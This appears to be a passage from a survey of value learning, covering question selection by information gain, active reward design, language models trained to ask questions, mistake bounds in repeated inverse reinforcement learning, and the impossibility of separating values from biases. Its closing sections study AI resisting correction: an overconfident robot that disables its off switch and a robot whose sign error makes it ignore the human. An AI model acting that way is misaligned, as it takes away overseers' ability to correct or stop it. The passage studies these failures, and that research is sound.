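Even the one-step value is easy to compute only when there are few decisions. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues describe the ideal question as the one that would most improve the agent's performance after it has learned from the answer. Finding it would mean working out the best policy for every possible answer to every possible question, which they consider intractable for realistic tasks. Their agent may also have to act in settings its designers haven't seen.

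Many methods therefore choose questions by information gain, which measures how much the agent expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the target. The unit is the bit. A yes/no answer that the agent thinks will be "yes" with probability p has an uncertainty, or entropy, of

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

The agent's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a question is this uncertainty minus the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the agent knew the target.

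Information gain doesn't measure whether an answer would help the agent decide. If the agent doesn't know whether its principal prefers tea or coffee, asking would provide information, but it wouldn't help the agent choose among the three plans if none of them involves drinks.

| Question | Chance of a correct answer | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B?" | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0 |
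| "A or B?" | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| "A or B?" | 0.9 | 0.53 | 3 |
| "A or B?" | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Tea or coffee?" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximises information gain will ask about tea before it asks a 90% reliable question about the plans. Soares describes the same behaviour on a larger scale, in a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns.

Information gain does have one great practical advantage, which is that it favours questions people can answer, as *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated. A popular earlier method, volume removal, chose the question whose answer would rule out the most candidates. For two options, its score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the agent's predicted probability that the person will pick the first option. The score is highest when p is one half, so a pair of identical options, between which the person can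 only pick at random, gets the top score. Volume removal can also choose options that differ but are too close to tell apart. For example, a robot that knows only that its owner's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

Information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer minus her own uncertainty about it. Two identical options leave both of them 1 bit uncertain, so the gain is zero. If half the candidate value functions would make her certain to pick the first option and the other half the second, the gain is 1 bit.

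Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people who used driving and ball-tossing simulations and 12 who worked with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage depends on the robot having a good model of when people find a choice hard.

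They also derived a stopping rule. They subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when the best available question scores below zero. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a list of questions provides at most the sum of the information each would provide if the robot asked it now. So if each question's penalty exceeds the information it would provide now, the list's total penalty exceeds the information the whole list would provide.

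The argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance, but an agent that picks its next question after hearing the last answer can do better. Suppose Henrik's favourite is one of 16 equally likely dishes, two at each of eight restaurants. Suppose also that "Which restaurant?" provides 3 bits and imposes a burden on him equivalent to 3.1 bits, while "Is it this dish?" provides 0.34 bits and imposes a burden of 0.4. Both questions score below zero, so an agent following the rule stops. But once Henrik has named the restaurant, asking about one of its two dishes provides 1 bit. Together, the two questions provide 4 bits for a burden of 3.5. The rule is therefore a useful approximation, but it is not always optimal, contrary to what Bıyık and colleagues claim. It also requires assigning a value to a bit, and the tea question shows that bits have no fixed value.

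### How much of the target to ask about

Learning about the whole target makes sense if the agent doesn't know what it will have to decide later. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function for an assistant that buys flights. She wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her function until the assistant picks the best flight on a practice list, a nonstop daytime flight for $7. None of her attempts led the assistant to a bad overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

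Ordinary inverse reward design learns only from Alice's final function, which doesn't reveal what she thinks of overnight flights. In the active version, she also picks the best of a small set of reward functions. For example, she might choose between two functions that ignore stops, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't want either flight if the $7 one were available, but picking the function that buys the $8 flight shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

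Mindermann and colleagues tested the method only with simulated designers, who answered 20 questions about flights or about paths through a grid. In an experiment with 10,000 reward functions, showing the designer all of them at once gave better results on the first question than showing a small set. But after as few as five questions, randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret in new environments. Choosing the sets by information gain helped further. The method can't learn about a feature that is missing from the practice environment.

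When the agent has only one task, much of the effort of learning the whole reward function is wasted. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It has time for only a few steps, and only two routes could be best. Both pass a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the other two foods, an apple and corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

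Their algorithm turns this into a procedure:

1. Draw several reward functions from the agent's current beliefs and find the best policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in value is the most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that will reduce that uncertainty the most.

In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated clips of its behaviour. After 20 questions, regret was 2.4 with this algorithm, 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with information gain about the whole reward function. With a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2. The reward functions this algorithm learned were accurate where accuracy affected the choice of policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

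This saving in questions required more computing time, about 40 hours for the full version compared with two or three for the simpler methods. In a larger test with 1,400 comparisons per task, the algorithm did better on average across standard walking, swimming and balancing tasks, but worse than random questions on a few of them. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward function learned for one environment may not be the best one for another.

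In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) propose a method that requires the designer to foresee the kinds of decision the agent will face, but not one particular decision. The designer specifies a measure of how similar two reward functions are for the intended use, such as whether they rank a set of realistic behaviours in the same order. The agent then asks the question it expects to make the remaining candidates most similar by that measure, and stops once they are all equivalent for the intended use. The set of behaviours can come from the place where the robot will work, even if people answer questions about a simulator. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to new domains.

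Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, instead looks for places where the agent's learned reward function may be wrong. It generates invented behaviour for the user to label, step by step, as good, unsafe or neutral. This includes behaviour the agent is most uncertain about, behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled before, and the behaviour that the learned function scores highest and lowest. Showing the highest-scoring behaviour is especially useful because an agent that optimises an inaccurate function will choose that behaviour. In the earlier example where the learned function gave plan B a value of 15 instead of 0, showing the user the highest-scoring plan would have caught the mistake.

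Because the user judges imagined behaviour, the agent can ask about dangerous actions without taking them. In a simulated navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. A program simulated the user in these tests too. Real users might find the imagined scenes confusing, and the method has a setting that makes them more realistic but less informative.

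### Helping the person to answer

A well-chosen question can still get a poor answer if the person attends to the wrong thing. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot that has already watched someone demonstrate how to carry a cup of coffee. She kept the cup away from her laptop but gave little thought to how close it came to people. A robot that assumes the demonstrations reflect everything she cares about will conclude that she doesn't mind the cup passing close to people, and it will have to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

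Earlier work showed how a robot can detect from a person's demonstrations which features they neglected. Merker and colleagues use this to rebuild the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person handled carefully, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to the neglected features. It also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those.

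In simulations of two tasks, the corrected beliefs improved the robot's choices by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard information gain. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in one configuration. When the person had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the results then got worse as the robot asked more questions, because answers about one feature alone don't reveal how to balance it against the others.

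Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found questions with explanations easier and less demanding, but they didn't significantly prefer them overall, and some disliked having to ignore the other features.

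The study has important limits. The researchers told participants which four objectives to pursue, so it tested how well people can convey an assigned target, not whether the robot can find out what they want. They also gave the robot the true list of neglected features, which it would normally have to work out with some errors. Directing someone's attention to one feature may also change her preferences as well as help her express them.

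### Language models that ask questions

Language models can ask about anything in ordinary words, but training them to ask good questions has proved difficult. A reward given only at the end of a conversation doesn't show which questions helped.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, reward each question separately. Their models play Twenty Questions against a simulated answerer. After each turn, the researchers read off the probability b that the model assigns to the correct word, and reward the turn by

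log(b after the answer) − log(b before the question)

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average of this quantity over possible targets is the information gain. In the version the researchers use for training, a turn that lowers the probability of the right word scores zero instead of losing points. So if that probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.2, the model is rewarded for the recovery despite making no overall progress. They found that training was more stable this way, and a separate penalty for each turn discourages such wasted turns.

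They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 1,000 words and tested them on 433 new ones. The larger model found the word in 34% of games, compared with 24% for a model trained mainly on the final result and 13% for the model before this training. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters, found it in 14%. The skill carried over to a test closer to value learning, where a model questions a simulated user about their background and preferences before giving advice. The new method improved scores on that test by up to 15% over earlier methods.

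The method needs the correct answer during training. Twenty Questions supplies one, but nobody has a record of what a real person values, so developers have to train on simulated users and rely on the skill transferring to real ones. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. They add a second model that guesses the user's type and reward the chat model when that guess improves. One version of the reward requires knowing the user's true type. Another works without it by rewarding any drop in uncertainty, but it rewards the chat model just as much when the second model becomes sure of the wrong type.

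Training on final results alone can even make a model rely less on the answers it gets. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found this in a medical task where a model questions a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis. Training raised the model's score from 41 to 61. But when the researchers replaced every patient reply with "Unknown", the untrained model's score fell by 10.75 points and the trained model's by only 5.5. The trained model was also more likely to stick to its first guess.

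The value-of-information formula helps explain how this happens. An answer has no value to an agent that will do the same thing whatever it hears. In the three-plan example, an agent that always carries out C earns 6 whether or not it asks "A or B?", so rewarding it for the outcome gives it no reason to ask. If it never asks, it also gets no practice using answers. Zou and colleagues call this "information self-locking", and they prove under simplifying assumptions that a model that starts with both weaknesses needs many training steps to overcome them.

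Their remedy labels each question as informative or not and shifts credit towards the informative ones. In one of their tasks, the model compares items to estimate a user's hidden weights for several attributes. A question counts as informative if neither item is better on every attribute, since otherwise the answer is obvious. A second set of labels records whether the model became more confident in the correct answer. With both sets of labels, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 18 to 80 on one version of this task, and the score on the medical task rose from 50.5 to 61.25.

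The method tolerates some wrong labels, but the results are erratic. The score fell from 80 to 40 when the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, but only to 65 when they flipped 20%. Both 2026 experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how badly the same trap affects the largest current models. But they show that a better final score is not evidence that a model has learned to ask.

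### How many questions it takes when the agent sets the tasks

One good answer can be enough for a single decision, as in the three-plan example, but learning the whole target takes more. A set of n yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2 to the power n candidates. Suppose one component of a reward function lies between −1 and 1, and the agent wants to know it to within 0.01. The range contains 100 intervals of the right width. Six answers can distinguish only 64 intervals, so the agent needs seven. For d components, it needs about 6.6 × d yes/no answers, or 133 if there are 20 components.

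*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how an agent can make far fewer requests to the person. In its set-up, the same person faces many tasks. Her reward in each task is the sum of a hidden part, which is the same in every task, and a task-specific part, which the agent knows. For a driver, the hidden part might include courtesy to pedestrians, and the known part might be a reward for parking the car. The agent learns from demonstrations of what she would do.

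Demonstrations in one task can't identify the hidden part, but if the agent can design the tasks, it can use binary search. It first sets the value of one reference state at zero, which it can do because adding the same amount to the reward of every state never affects a choice. In each other state, the person can either stay there or move to the reference state for good. The agent attaches a known bonus R to staying. If w is the hidden value of the state, the person stays when w + R is above zero and leaves when it is below, so her choice shows whether w is above or below −R.

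Suppose the hidden value of standing on the rug is −0.3:

| Bonus for staying | Value of staying | What the owner does | Remaining range for the hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Stays | −0.5 to 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | Leaves | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 0.375 | 0.075 | Stays | −0.375 to −0.25 |

Each demonstration halves the range, so after n of them the midpoint is within 1/2ⁿ of the truth. Seven demonstrations give an error of at most 0.008. The number needed doesn't depend on how many states there are, because each demonstration shows what the person would do in every state. With 20 hidden values, seven demonstrations contain 140 yes/no answers.

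The search needs so few questions only if every answer is correct. As it closes in, the person has to choose between options that are almost equally good, which is the kind of question Bıyık and colleagues tried to avoid. By the seventh demonstration, staying and leaving differ in value by at most 0.016. With Boltzmann errors and β = 1, the rug's owner would choose correctly at most 50.4% of the time. Late errors do little damage because little is at stake, but an early one can't be undone. If she stays by mistake in the first task, the search discards every value below zero. Even if all her later answers are correct, the agent will end up believing that she hardly minds the rug.

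An agent that expects errors can lower the probabilities of candidates that conflict with an answer instead of discarding them, but it then needs more answers. A yes/no answer that is right 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits of information, so determining one component takes about 13 answers instead of seven. If the answers are right 73% of the time, it takes more than 40.

### How many mistakes it makes when the tasks are imposed

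Usually the agent can't choose which tasks the person it serves will face. Amin and colleagues therefore consider a second case, where the tasks arrive in any order, possibly the worst one for the agent. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person objects and demonstrates what she would have done. The agent tries to keep the total number of these mistakes low.

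The algorithm keeps track of an ellipsoid that contains all the remaining candidates. This is a stretched ball with one dimension for each of the d hidden weights. The algorithm always acts as if the ellipsoid's centre, c, were the true target. After each mistake, it cuts the ellipsoid in half through c, keeps the half that fits the demonstration, and draws the smallest ellipsoid around that half.

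The proof that this works compares the two policies. Let x list the share of time that the agent's policy spends in each state, counting earlier steps more heavily, and let y be the same list for the person's policy. The value of a policy is the sum of these shares multiplied by the rewards, which a dot represents here. If w is the true target, the person's policy is better than the agent's by more than ε:

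(w + R) · (y − x) > ε

The agent chose its policy because it was the best one for c, so

(c + R) · (y − x) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(w − c) · (y − x) > ε

The agent keeps the candidates for which the left-hand side, with the candidate in place of w, is at least zero. The true target is always among them, and so is every candidate whose components are all within ε/2 of the true ones. The region therefore can't shrink below a certain size. But each cut reduces the volume of the ellipsoid by at least a fixed proportion, which depends only on d. Dividing the total possible shrinkage (on a logarithmic scale) by the shrinkage per mistake gives the bound:

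number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d ÷ ε)

The limit on the agent's mistakes grows roughly as d² × log(d/ε), where d is the number of weights. With three weights and ε = 0.01, the agent makes at most 157 mistakes, however long it works and whatever tasks it faces. With 20 weights, the limit is about 6,300.

No method can avoid all mistakes. Amin and colleagues imagine an opponent who sets tasks that each depend on one hidden weight and chooses the known reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. Each round through the d weights roughly halves the uncertainty about each weight, and the agent makes about d/2 mistakes. The opponent can continue until the uncertainty is close to ε, so the number of mistakes must grow at least as fast as d × log(1/ε). For three weights and ε = 0.01, the proof guarantees an average of about four mistakes. The upper limit is 157, so the fewest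 mistakes a method can guarantee is known only to within a wide range.

The limit on mistakes doesn't guarantee that the agent eventually learns the target. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing else, and it may then fail at the next unfamiliar task. The limit also counts all mistakes equally. Six thousand clumsy parking attempts might be tolerable in a simulator, but a single mistake may be too many for a decision like the ones in prenatal testing, so there the agent should ask before it acts.

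### What the counts assume about people

These counts depend on assumptions that real people don't meet. The person has to behave perfectly in every task, including strange ones the agent invents, and her hidden values have to stay the same throughout. She must also simply add those values to the known reward. For example, a bonus for standing on the rug must offset her dislike of it point for point, and she must not find the offer insulting or suspect a trick. Repeating the questions won't correct her errors if they are systematic.

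The person also has to reveal her complete policy, or at least how much time she would spend in each state when following it. Amin and colleagues let her instead show a single run from the point where the agent went wrong. The bound on mistakes then grows by a factor of about 1/ε², which is 10,000 when ε is 0.01.

The agent has to know how each environment works and which features could matter. If nobody has told Henrik's shopping agent that foods can interfere with medicines, no number of answers about salt and price will lead it to that feature.

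Finally, the person has to notice whenever the agent falls short by more than ε. Amin and colleagues reply that if she doesn't realise a policy could be better, it arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable if the target is what she wants now. But if the target is what Henrik would want if he knew about his medicine, the agent could wrongly buy him grapefruit juice every week for years without a recorded mistake, because he would never object to it.

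## Telling values apart from mistakes

Henrik orders low-salt meals and then eats pizza. He may value the pizza more than his health, or he may value his health more and give in to temptation every evening. His agent should stock pizza in the first case and keep it out of the house in the second. If he would eat the same meals either way, the agent can't tell the two cases apart by watching him for longer. The Boltzmann model doesn't help either, because it describes random slips, not a weakness that recurs every evening.

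### Any values can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person's behaviour depends on a reward function R and a planner p, which is the process, with all its biases, that turns values into behaviour. If π is the behaviour, then π = p(R).
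2. The agent observes only π. Armstrong and Mindermann make its task as easy as possible by letting it know exactly what the person would do in every situation.
3. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour.
4. Every reward function therefore fits everything the agent could observe. To rule any of them out, the agent needs an assumption about the planner or the values themselves.

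Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. They compare their result to Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The ambiguity they describe is also harder to reduce than the ambiguity left by error-free answers, which an agent can often reduce by observing the person in new environments.

Four pairs of planner and reward function show how badly an agent could go wrong:

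| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Henrik |
|---|---|---|
| Produces his behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | He wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Everything he does is a mistake |
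| The reverse of his true planner | The reverse of his true reward function | He wants the opposite of what he really wants |

An agent can't protect itself well against this ignorance. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from research on corrupted reward signals, which says that for any policy the agent follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. In the three-plan example, suppose the target could be u1, which gives A, B and C the values 10, 0 and 6, or its reverse, −u1. Compared with the best plan, C loses 4 under u1 and 6 under −u1. Plan A loses 0 and 10, and plan B loses 10 and 0. Each plan's two losses add up to 10, the gap between the best plan and the worst, so one of them must be at least 5.

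### Why simpler explanations are no safer

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference isn't enough to tell a person's values apart from their mistakes. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

Any pair that fits Henrik's behaviour can generate it by running the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The first three pairs in the table consist of that program and a few extra lines, so they are nearly as short as a fitting pair can be. The fourth is the true pair with two minus signs added, which makes it only slightly longer. Counting running time as well as length doesn't change these results.

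Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much longer than the first three, because it has to specify which of Henrik's actions are mistakes and how large each one is. In one experiment they cite, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and include how strong it is in each person.

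The claim that the true pair is longer than its rivals is a conjecture, but it matters a lot because each extra bit of length halves a pair's probability under a simplicity prior. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than its rivals, it would be about a million times as probable as each of them, and an agent that prefers simpler pairs would find it, whereas 20 extra bits would make it about a million times less probable. As evidence that the true pair is longer, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, and that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. Even if the conjecture is false, nothing guarantees that the true pair is shorter than its reverse.

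### Answers are behaviour too

The agent could simply ask Henrik whether he wants the pizza or is giving in to temptation. But his reply is one more thing he does, so it also comes from his planner, and the theorem applies to it as well. The Boltzmann model makes this easy to see. It uses β and u only as a product, and

β × u(x) = (−β) × (−u(x))

A principal with target u1 who tends to name the better plan gives the same answers, with the same frequencies, as a principal with target −u1 who tends to name the worse one. The agent can't tell them apart by asking "Did you mean that?", because the first principal truthfully says yes and the second also says yes, even though the true answer is no.

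Everyone who asks a question assumes that β is positive, meaning that a sincere answer is more likely to be right than wrong. This very modest normative assumption rules out the reversed pair, but it doesn't settle whether Henrik's mistake is in what he says or what he does. He says he wants to look after his health, and he eats pizza. If his statement is accurate and eating pizza is a lapse, he values his health more. If eating pizza reflects his values and he is only saying what he thinks he ought to say, he values the pizza more. Both readings are consistent with a positive β, because he could be right about most things in either case. For the same reason, the agent couldn't learn whether the gamblers' prices or their choices showed what they valued.

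If the agent let Henrik decide which of his choices were mistakes, his answer would partly depend on how the agent asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also cite evidence that people's reports of their own values vary with the order of the questions.

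People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and hope researchers can identify a small set of these and build them into a machine.

Such assumptions could also concern how a person reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a confident Bob. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Alternatively, she may want to flatter him by letting him win, having guessed from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. These two explanations give her opposite reward functions. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. This works only if a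 variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and brains have no labelled variables.

### Learning a person's biases from known cases

Some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep writing it and still misses the deadline. An agent that assumed the wrong bias might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could rewrite it.

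They tested two methods that both assume a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first learns a model of how the person plans from tasks where the person's reward function is known, then uses it to infer rewards in other tasks. The second also assumes that the person is close to optimal. It starts with a planning model trained on optimal behaviour, then adjusts the model and the rewards together.

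The people in these tests were programs that moved around a grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. One was optimal and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each also had a noisy version that made Boltzmann errors. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the rewards it had inferred, averaged over the six demonstrators in each group:

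| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 87% | 47% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% | 3% |
| Assume an optimal planner, calculated almost exactly | 96% | 48% |

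The fifth row shows the practical effect of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The learner earned almost nothing when it did not assume that the person was roughly competent.

All but the last method used a neural network that only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one, but that the approximation hurt performance more than the learning helped. Their results support the second conclusion for demonstrators without noise, where the near-exact calculation earned 96%, but not for noisy ones, where it earned 48%, far less than either learned planner. The comparison doesn't include a near-exact planner that allows for noise, which might have done well with both kinds of demonstrator.

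*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer what a person wants directly from what they do. On the same grid tasks, the network came close to the maximum with every kind of demonstrator. It also learned from a simulated robot arm that only gestured towards where an object should go. A second robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

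In another test, the arm always reached for the wrong place, in the most extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The method can handle this because the error is consistent, so the network can learn to undo it. Known rewards therefore solve even the reversed-planner problem. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that people behave the same way during training and in use.

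The difficulty is getting the known rewards. In a simulation, the experimenters choose them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that with real people, experimenters would have to infer the rewards from what people do or say, using their own assumptions about which biases are at work. In a game with cash prizes, experimenters know more about the rewards, but players may also care about looking clever or finishing early. What experimenters learn about biases in one task also has to apply to other tasks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, Henrik's mistakes in adding up a bill, which has a correct total, may reveal little about why he eats pizza.

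### Inferring values from other values

An agent can also use the connections among a person's values. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, notes that most people have never had the chance to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. Anyone can still predict it, because a scorpion threatens other things they value, such as their health. On this account, the value of an outcome is whatever the person values in it for its own sake, plus the difference she expects it to make to other outcomes:

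V(o) = r(o) + expected value of its consequences if o happens − expected value if it doesn't

Suppose Miriam gives catching flu a value of −100 and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value the vaccination for its own sake, it is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. An agent that knows how she feels about flu can predict that she will want the vaccine. An agent that doesn't know, but sees her get vaccinated, can infer that she wants to avoid flu. An agent can also detect some mistakes. If it knows that Ben hates anchovies and sees him pick up a tin of them, it can infer that he probably thought it was tuna.

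This would let an agent learn more from each answer, and it would help with outcomes that no question has covered. But it still needs the normative assumption that people choose means that suit their ends, given what they believe. If Miriam got vaccinated only to keep a friend company, the agent would wrongly infer that she worries about flu.

### When a known bias helps

A person's biases can even make her values easier to learn. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone walking across a frozen lake, with a large reward far away and a smaller one nearby that may be worth nothing. A perfectly rational person goes to the large reward in either case, so an observer learns nothing about the small one from her route. A short-sighted person goes to the small reward only if it is worth something, so the observer can tell from her route whether it is.

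They found the same effect in simulated driving. The driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, including how much she wanted to go fast. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify her preferences, while one who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none. In small random environments, every bias they tested, except one modelled on loss aversion, was more informative at some strength than perfect rationality.

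The agent gains this information only if it knows about the bias. If it treats the short-sighted walker as nearly rational, it will conclude that the small reward is almost as good as the large one. Chan and colleagues found that assuming Boltzmann errors in a person with a different bias could produce worse estimates than ignoring her behaviour. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength was often much better. An approximate model of a person's bias may therefore be enough, but researchers still need a way to find out which kind of bias she has.

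### The cost of a wrong answer model

Assumptions about the planner include assumptions about how a person's errors are related. Suppose the principal answers A to three versions of "A or B?", and each answer is 90% reliable. If her errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of u1 by 9. The odds become 729 to 1, so the agent should be 99.9% confident in u1. But she may have read the labels of the two plans the wrong way round. If that one mistake would make all three answers wrong, the second and third answers add nothing, and the agent should be only 90% confident.

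Asking more questions of the same kind won't reveal a single misunderstanding that reverses every answer. If the probability of such a misunderstanding is m, the agent's confidence should never rise above 1 − m, however many answers agree.

The mistake also affects whether the agent asks another question. Suppose it could ask one that avoids the misunderstanding, for instance by describing the plans instead of using their labels, and that this question is also 90% reliable. An agent that is 90% confident of u1 has a reason to ask, because a contradictory answer would make it switch to plan C. An agent that is 99.9% confident would still be 99% sure of u1 after a contradictory answer. It would carry out plan A whatever she said, so it sees no value in asking.

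Other errors in the model can do just as much harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that nearly all models of behaviour are sensitive to wrong assumptions about how much a person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world. The paper suggests that a small error of this kind will presumably have only a small effect on the best policies. But Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, even a tiny error in the model of behaviour can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function.

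An agent may also be wrong to assume that a person acts as if nobody were learning from her. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and each staple 0.48. If she thought only of her own two items, she would make two paperclips, and the robot would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot learns that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

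### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to accept correction

The human in that game knows more than the robot about their shared reward, so the robot has a reason to let her correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case, in which a robot is considering an action whose value to the human it doesn't know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

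Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10 to her, and the robot thinks it is probably good:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Let a perfect judge decide | Let a 95% reliable judge decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 9.49 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a human who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it has any real doubt. As with questions, it gains because her decision provides information. If she makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh them against its own uncertainty. In this example, where a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, it defers only if her chance of deciding correctly is higher than its confidence in its own choice. Sometimes the robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving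 car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a first step in which the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

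A designer can't make a robot safe simply by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the robot's value to the human, and more so when it has many actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, however, defers too little. The agent that heard three answers should be 90% confident and let a 95% reliable principal decide, but it is 99.9% confident, so it disables the switch.

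### Errors the agent doesn't suspect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to accept correction. In its example, a robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. With this error, the robot expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it chooses that action whatever the human tells it.

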